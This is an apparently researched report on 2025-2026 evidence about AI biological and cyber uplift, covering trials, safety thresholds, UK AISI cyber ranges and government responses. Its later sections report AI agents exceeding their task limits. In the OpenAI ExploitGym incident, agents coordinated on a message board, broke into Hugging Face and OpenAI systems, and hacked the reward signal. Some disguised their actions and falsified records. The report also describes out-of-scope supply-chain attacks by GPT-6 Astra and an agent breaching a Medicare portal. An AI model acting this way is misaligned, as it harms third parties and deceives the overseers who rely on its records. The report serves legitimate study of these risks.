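Uplift is the success rate of people who use a model and the internet, divided by the success rate of people who use the internet alone. If 25% complete a task with both and 10% complete it with the internet alone, the uplift is 2.5 times. Most people can still fail when uplift is high, as when a fivefold uplift raises the success rate from 1% to 5%. Many of the tests that companies cite do not measure uplift.

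The cheapest approach is to question the model. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems that virologists face in the laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Testers can repeat the test on every new model and compare the scores. The test measures whether the model has the knowledge, but a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, and no written test measures a person's manual skill.

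Scores near a threshold can also mislead. Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 on its long-form virology tasks as notable. Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model in June 2026, scored 0.77 on one of these tasks, although two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic did not think the newer model was less capable. It gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks.

Experts can find kinds of help that test questions don't cover. OpenAI (2024) had 46 biologists compare o1's answers with those of human experts. The biologists preferred o1's answers in 75% of comparisons for accuracy and 80% for ease of carrying out. Six biologists also worked with o1 for a week. All six found that it sped up their searches, and two said it helped significantly with information they would not have found online, though it sometimes invented details. But experts have judgement that novices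 lack, and they disagree with each other. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes experts' conclusions from tests of an earlier model as "mixed".

Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of these trials, including the following.

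| Trial | Setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 red-team groups, 2024 | Planning | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Planning | 2.53 times |
| Novices on computer-based biology tasks, 2026 | On screen | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 8 people, 2025 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot study, 10 people, 2025 | Laboratory | Leaned towards the group with AI, but too small to tell |

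The newer trials on paper and on screen found large effects, but the laboratory trials did not. One participant's poor performance can change the result of a laboratory trial with only eight or ten people. Paper trials are also limited, because a plan can score well and still fail in practice. In Anthropic's earlier study, novices with a model did somewhat better than those without, but even the best plan written with a model had critical mistakes that would have made it fail.

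### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that reached the threshold and for any that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below it. The policy also let the company apply them as a precaution, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* presents the decision that way. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, came out under the ordinary ASL-2 standard, according to the models' shared system card. Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial was 1.70 times, which is consistent with treating the two models differently.

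The new protections were narrow. Classifiers, separate AI programs that read users' requests and the model's answers, blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to stop long chains of assistance, and above all "universal jailbreaks", methods that repeatedly get round a model's refusals. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protected the model weights. One limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out such large files. Anthropic designed these protections mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups.

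OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it treated the agent as High and added monitoring and stricter refusals. It had not treated any of its earlier products as High. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had said that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because it could not replace hands-on laboratory skills.

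In both cases, the company made its decision because it was unsure what its tests could rule out. A rating of "High" or "ASL-3" does not mean that a novice had made something dangerous with a model's help, even in a simulation.

### CB-1 reached, CB-2 not

Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, labels them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

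Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is on general release, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. It concluded that the model does not meet the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

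The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in planning how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that independent graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

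Anthropic inferred that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams, and none of them worked without the model. The generalists' own skill, or how they were paired, could also explain the result.

In a more direct test of the danger, five teams of three worked on catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5's help. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but Anthropic's reviewers found critical gaps in every plan when they stress-tested it. Across the exercises, testers found that the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced new ideas. It tended to propose elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic considered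 the weak ideas and poor strategic judgement the strongest reasons against rating the model CB-2.

Anthropic handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. It would have needed compelling evidence to place Mythos 5 below CB-1, but it placed the model below CB-2 even though it considered it "near the border". Under the rule Anthropic had described in 2025, a model that close would have needed the stricter standard. The classification mattered less than it might have because Anthropic added protections against the CB-2 danger anyway. New classifiers redirect Fable 5 users' frontier biology requests to an older model.

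Anthropic's remaining concern is that a determined, sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. On September 1, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about the successor, Mythos 5.1, judging that it has CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", falls short of CB-2.

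### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's claim about o1, that models cannot replace laboratory skills, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their study was much larger than any earlier test of the claim. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The models ran without safety classifiers that could have blocked their answers.

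The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%). The cell-growing gap narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

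Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access could therefore help substantially or slightly reduce the chance of success. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

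The result doesn't refute the warnings. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to choose, which later models may get right.

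The result doesn't confirm the warnings either. The interval is consistent with no effect, and the tasks were easier than making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so someone who completed them all would still be far from having a weapon.

The trial does make it hard to defend the claim that the models of mid-2025 gave novices dramatic new abilities in the lab. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had just activated ASL-3, with the classifiers off. Amodei's forecast of two to three years, made in July 2023, pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026, and the trial took place as that period began. Models plainly were not filling in all the missing pieces for novices then, but the trial cannot show whether they were a year later, when Anthropic released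 Mythos 5.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected a larger effect. Before the results came out, they predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They would consider a human-caused outbreak about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The pooled estimate of the typical effect in 2025 is well below fivefold.

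### Newer trials, and the question of experts

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The most recent trial of any kind is in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November. Reflection compared how well its new model, Beam, and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work. It found no statistically significant result, and one participant was a marked outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a small comparison of two models can't establish that by itself. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

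Novices may not be the right people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post on the trial, argues that AI will help experts before it helps novices, and that help for experts matters more for existential risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, gives this some support. It suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The review also cites demonstrations of AI systems that plan and run physical experiments. If such systems become widely available, a novice's lack of laboratory skill will be less of a barrier than it was in 2025.

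The argument is fairly persuasive for existential risk, because a weapon that could threaten all of humanity would presumably have to be new, and scarce expertise is the obstacle to making one. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because Amodei was worried about how many people could carry out an attack, and there are far more science graduates than world-leading specialists. The trial by Hong and colleagues is relevant to CB-1 but not CB-2, since its participants roughly fit CB-1's description of people with basic technical backgrounds.

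CB-2 is also much harder to test. Anthropic could not make what Mythos 5 had designed to see whether it worked, and nobody should run that experiment. Judgements about new weapons will therefore probably keep depending on written plans, substitute tasks and expert opinion.

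## Offensive cyber skill: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, 2026

The evidence on offensive cyber skill, the ability to break into computer systems, is firmer than the evidence on biological weapons because testers can run a cyberattack on an isolated network and see whether it succeeds. In 2026 this evidence led Anthropic to brief governments about a model it had decided not to release generally, and led OpenAI to declare for the first time that a model had reached the highest cyber level in its framework.

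### What Anthropic reported in April

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

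After finding a flaw, an attacker has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner never allowed. The attacker often has to combine several exploits to get past successive defences. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and then join them together worried Anthropic most.

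*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability, and let it work on its own. On known flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Across about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. The skill came with general improvements in coding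 and reasoning, so other developers could expect to get it the same way.

The results have limits, most of which Anthropic disclosed. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a successful exploit, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Of the three examples Anthropic featured in its announcement, one was a flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and another was a flaw that Carlini and colleagues themselves thought would be hard to exploit. The third was more serious: the model chained several Linux flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control.

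Outsiders could not check the total of "thousands", because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it had them at the time. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic extrapolated from this to estimate that there were more than a thousand critical flaws. But it sent the contractors the flaws it considered most severe, not a random sample, so they may not agree as often with the ratings of the rest.

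Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyber skill and did not require the company to hold the model back. Anthropic noted in the model's system card that its decision to do so did not stem from the policy. In the same document, the company concluded that catastrophic risks from its models "remain low".

### Whom Anthropic briefed, and what they did

Before the announcement, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on what the model could do in cyber attack and defence. They included staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. The Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, attributes this account to an unnamed company official.

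The financial authorities acted fastest. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice. The failure of any of these banks could endanger the financial system. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning a similar meeting.

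White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the Washington meeting on the record, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic's documents describe the restriction as the company's own decision and do not make release conditional on official approval.

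The security agencies' response was less orderly, partly because Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was nevertheless using Mythos by April, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). CISA, which is responsible for helping power companies and hospitals, got full access only around June, roughly two months after it learned of the danger. Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had still not told the agency clearly how to use the model.

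Claims about Mythos's hacking ability grew stronger as officials repeated them. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed US official then gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Warner's version left out this distinction between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

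On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most capable models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, traces the plans for the order to the Mythos announcement. Developers do not have to take part, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the NSA's director would have too much discretion over which models to examine, and that the government could use the vetting against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

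Ten days later, the government used a different, compulsory power against Anthropic. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

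### The UK tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile run its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model breaks into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test separate skills, so AISI had also built a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attacker must carry out a long sequence of steps.

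The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the new Mythos version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed this range, which simulates operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

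Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions of Mythos were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would still split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 by chance more than a third of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, but the April model's failure there showed little about its skill with industrial controls, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers.

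The institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster rate, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

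A cyber range is easier to attack than a defended network. The testers told the model to attack and gave it a way in, whereas a real attacker first has to get inside. The range also had no human defenders and little intrusion-detection software, so the model faced no consequences for triggering alerts. In a company with a good security team, a suspicious login may raise an alert, and someone can disconnect the machine or change the passwords, so the attacker loses what it has gained.

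Even a small risk of detection at each step adds up over 32 steps. If each step carried a 5% chance of being noticed, and being noticed ended the attack, a model that could otherwise complete every step would get through unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). But a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs could try ten such networks and, with the same odds against each, would get into at least one about 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a model could similarly be unreliable against any particular well-run organisation and still be very useful to criminals.

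The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Some coverage, such as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, instead stated that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, although the institute had not tested it against any. Anthropic's system card does report one relevant failure from an outside test, in which the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

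Performance was still rising when each attempt reached the institute's computing limit. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, considered the results independent support for Anthropic's claims. He also repeated Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for it to search, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Large banks can probably afford that, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not be able to.

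### OpenAI declares Astra Critical

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a formal level for this danger. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview in April comes fairly close to the first criterion, so the two companies' different labels partly reflect their different rules.

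OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a precautionary classification on August 7, when it could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1, it concluded that the model had reached that level, though OpenAI was assessing its own model. On September 3, the company began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests, and only selected users get the full capabilities.

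OpenAI therefore judged that it could sell the model despite its "Critical" rating, in a version with the dangerous part blocked. That decision depends heavily on how well the block works. Defending Fable 5 in June, Anthropic wrote that probably no developer could yet make a model that fully resists workarounds to such blocks.

On September 28, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of its task. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks took place in a simulation, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so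 the rate describes the underlying model rather than the product customers use.

The result reflects both propensity and capability, which are hard to separate because the percentages count only completed attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol might have attempted attacks as often as Astra and failed more, which would make Astra more skilled but no more prone to exceed its instructions. A model that detected that it was in a simulation might also have treated the out-of-scope targets as part of the exercise. Neither explanation is very reassuring, because a company that gives an agent a job needs to know that the agent won't attack a third party while doing it, whatever the reason. By then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations.

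### The case against alarm

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, titled one of his pieces *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. For Mythos, the strongest evidence for that view is that other models could do much of the same work. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to SecurityWeek. They were trying to get the June order lifted, so they had an interest in playing down the danger, but many of them regularly used other models for security audits and knew the tools from that work.

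Other sceptics have tried to reproduce the vulnerability findings with smaller models. A success proves less if the testers showed the model the faulty passage of code, because searching a large program for the flaw is much of the difficulty. A model that recognises a flaw may also be unable to exploit it, so reproducing the findings does not refute the more worrying claim that Mythos Preview can build working exploits. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently picked out the same two promising flaws as Mythos Preview but could not turn them into working exploits.

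The UK results are better evidence on whether Mythos was unique. In April it was clearly ahead, since no other model had finished the 32-step range. By May, GPT-5.5 had equalled its April score. So the experts were largely right by the time they wrote, at least about this kind of attack. But Anthropic had also predicted that rivals would catch up quickly when it warned that the capability would soon spread. GPT-5.5's progress is a good argument against suspending one company's models, but it gives little reason to think that the capability is harmless.

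Sceptics also charge that alarm about Claude Mythos Preview helps Anthropic sell access to it. Anthropic gave participants up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge them afterwards at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes). According to a later Bloomberg report, the model received an unusual endorsement in April, when Bessent and Powell urged the country's largest banks to use it on their own systems. By June 2, Anthropic had extended access to another 150 organisations.

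The commercial motive is real but explains only part of what happened. Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release, at least for a time, and a company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to let a government laboratory test its claims. The alarm also hurt Anthropic, because once officials believed that these models were a national security matter, they shut off two of its products over a finding the company considered trivial. Anthropic then had to argue, much like its critics, that rival models could do the same. Most importantly, tests by UK AISI, which had nothing to sell, confirmed a large advance, although they could not confirm that well-defended organisations were in danger.

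### Whether the evidence supports a warning of catastrophe or extinction

Whether offensive cyber skill poses a catastrophic risk depends on the definition of catastrophe. Anthropic's scaling policy reserves the term for the most severe harms, but the Mythos Preview system card also gives the definition Anthropic uses for regulators. That definition includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage.

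The evidence supports a warning in the regulatory sense. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, so a billion-dollar incident would add only 0.2% to the annual total. A model that automates attacks on weak networks could plausibly cause such an incident, especially if an attack spread through widely used software. Deaths are harder to predict. Attacks on hospitals already endanger patients, but the public evidence on industrial systems comes mainly from one simulated range that a model completed three times in ten.

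Defenders can use the same models, which limits the harm; biological weapons have no close equivalent to this defence. Once someone reports a flaw, the software's maintainers can fix it and send the fix to millions of machines. Carlini and colleagues point out that people feared automated bug-finding tools would help attackers when they first appeared, and that defenders now depend on them. They expect AI to benefit defenders more in the long run but think the transition "may be tumultuous". That seems reasonable, though it assumes that people install the fixes, and many organisations take months to do so or never do.

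None of these tests comes close to showing that AI could cause human extinction. Even a very destructive cyberattack would leave most people alive and able to repair or replace the machines. Offensive cyber skill could lead to extinction only through some further step, such as a nuclear war set off by an attack, or AI systems using the skill to escape human control and stay outside it. Many AI researchers worry about the second route. The out-of-scope attacks in the Astra tests are more relevant to it than the 32-step range, because they concern what a model does without being asked. But those attacks lasted only for the length of a simulated task, and they do not show that a model seeks lasting independence from people or could maintain it against determined opposition.

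Anthropic did not claim that Mythos Preview threatened humanity's survival, but the company wrote in the system card that it was "alarming" that the world seemed on course to develop superhuman systems rapidly without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. It based this concern on more than cyber skill, including rare cases in which models took forbidden actions and its own growing reliance on subjective judgement to assess models. Bessent and Powell warned the banks about cyber risk, and the evidence supported that warning.

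## Agents that left their test environments: Hugging Face and other breaches, 2026

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and Astra on simulated networks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into a real company, the model-hosting site Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it. Because the agents had breached a real network, nobody had to ask whether a test score would carry over to one. People disagreed about whether the breach happened because the test was badly built or because OpenAI could no longer contain its systems.

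### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, an agent has to get the flag by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI later let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on ways to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

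OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server. On July 8, an agent that was stuck on its task left a request for help there, and others answered. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents coordinated the work by giving others assignments. Some ran experiments to help the group, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

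The trouble began with tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had also read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for answers. Either way, the agents were reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task in a way the developers did not intend. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents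 could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents' chains of thought show that many recognised the attack as outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called it "arguably unauthorized", then noted that the goal was a solution. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one agent declined and described the activity as malicious.

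At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied also expressed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain actions that an agent had successfully disguised. All the disguised actions they found were small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But a method that hides an action from a scorer could also hide it from a human who relies on the same record.

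The investigation has serious limits, which its report describes. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The main numbers are fairly reliable because the investigators could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on which extracts GPT-5.6 Sol chose.

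### Who knew, and when

OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw instances of both |
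| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashed the server; OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control, made repairs and resumed testing | Security leaders, who did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shut them out on July 13 |
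| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent and said that it had told law enforcement | The public |
| July 19 | An alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

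OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that the investigators identified, stopped running at about the same time early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face dealt with the remaining agents. On July 17, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The July 19 alert came from a separate intrusion, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's research network.

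Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events from the intrusion but could not tell which company's model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If OpenAI had not detected and disclosed the second intrusion, the public might still not know whose agents were responsible.

Some of OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the decisive evidence six weeks before the attack, and others had seen it two weeks before. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not have that evidence, or did not understand it. They treated the incident as a break-in to one server. Their team revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used, and testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The report by Wijk and colleagues does not establish who should have acted, because OpenAI's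 handling of the incident was outside its scope.

### The Medicare portal

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found an earlier one in Australia. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal agent without the usual safeguards was working on a question about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23.

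OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. The company told Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email in a routine check about 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on September 19.

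The "low" rating was reasonable for the data involved, since OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent read patient records, personal information or passwords. But the rating did not reflect the more important finding, which concerned propensity: the agent had broken into a government computer to answer an ordinary research question. Services Australia's security chief said on September 19 that his staff had not yet involved the AI Safety Institute because they had concentrated on checking and repairing the flaw. They were treating the report as a website problem rather than as evidence of how an AI system behaves, much as OpenAI's responders had done in July.

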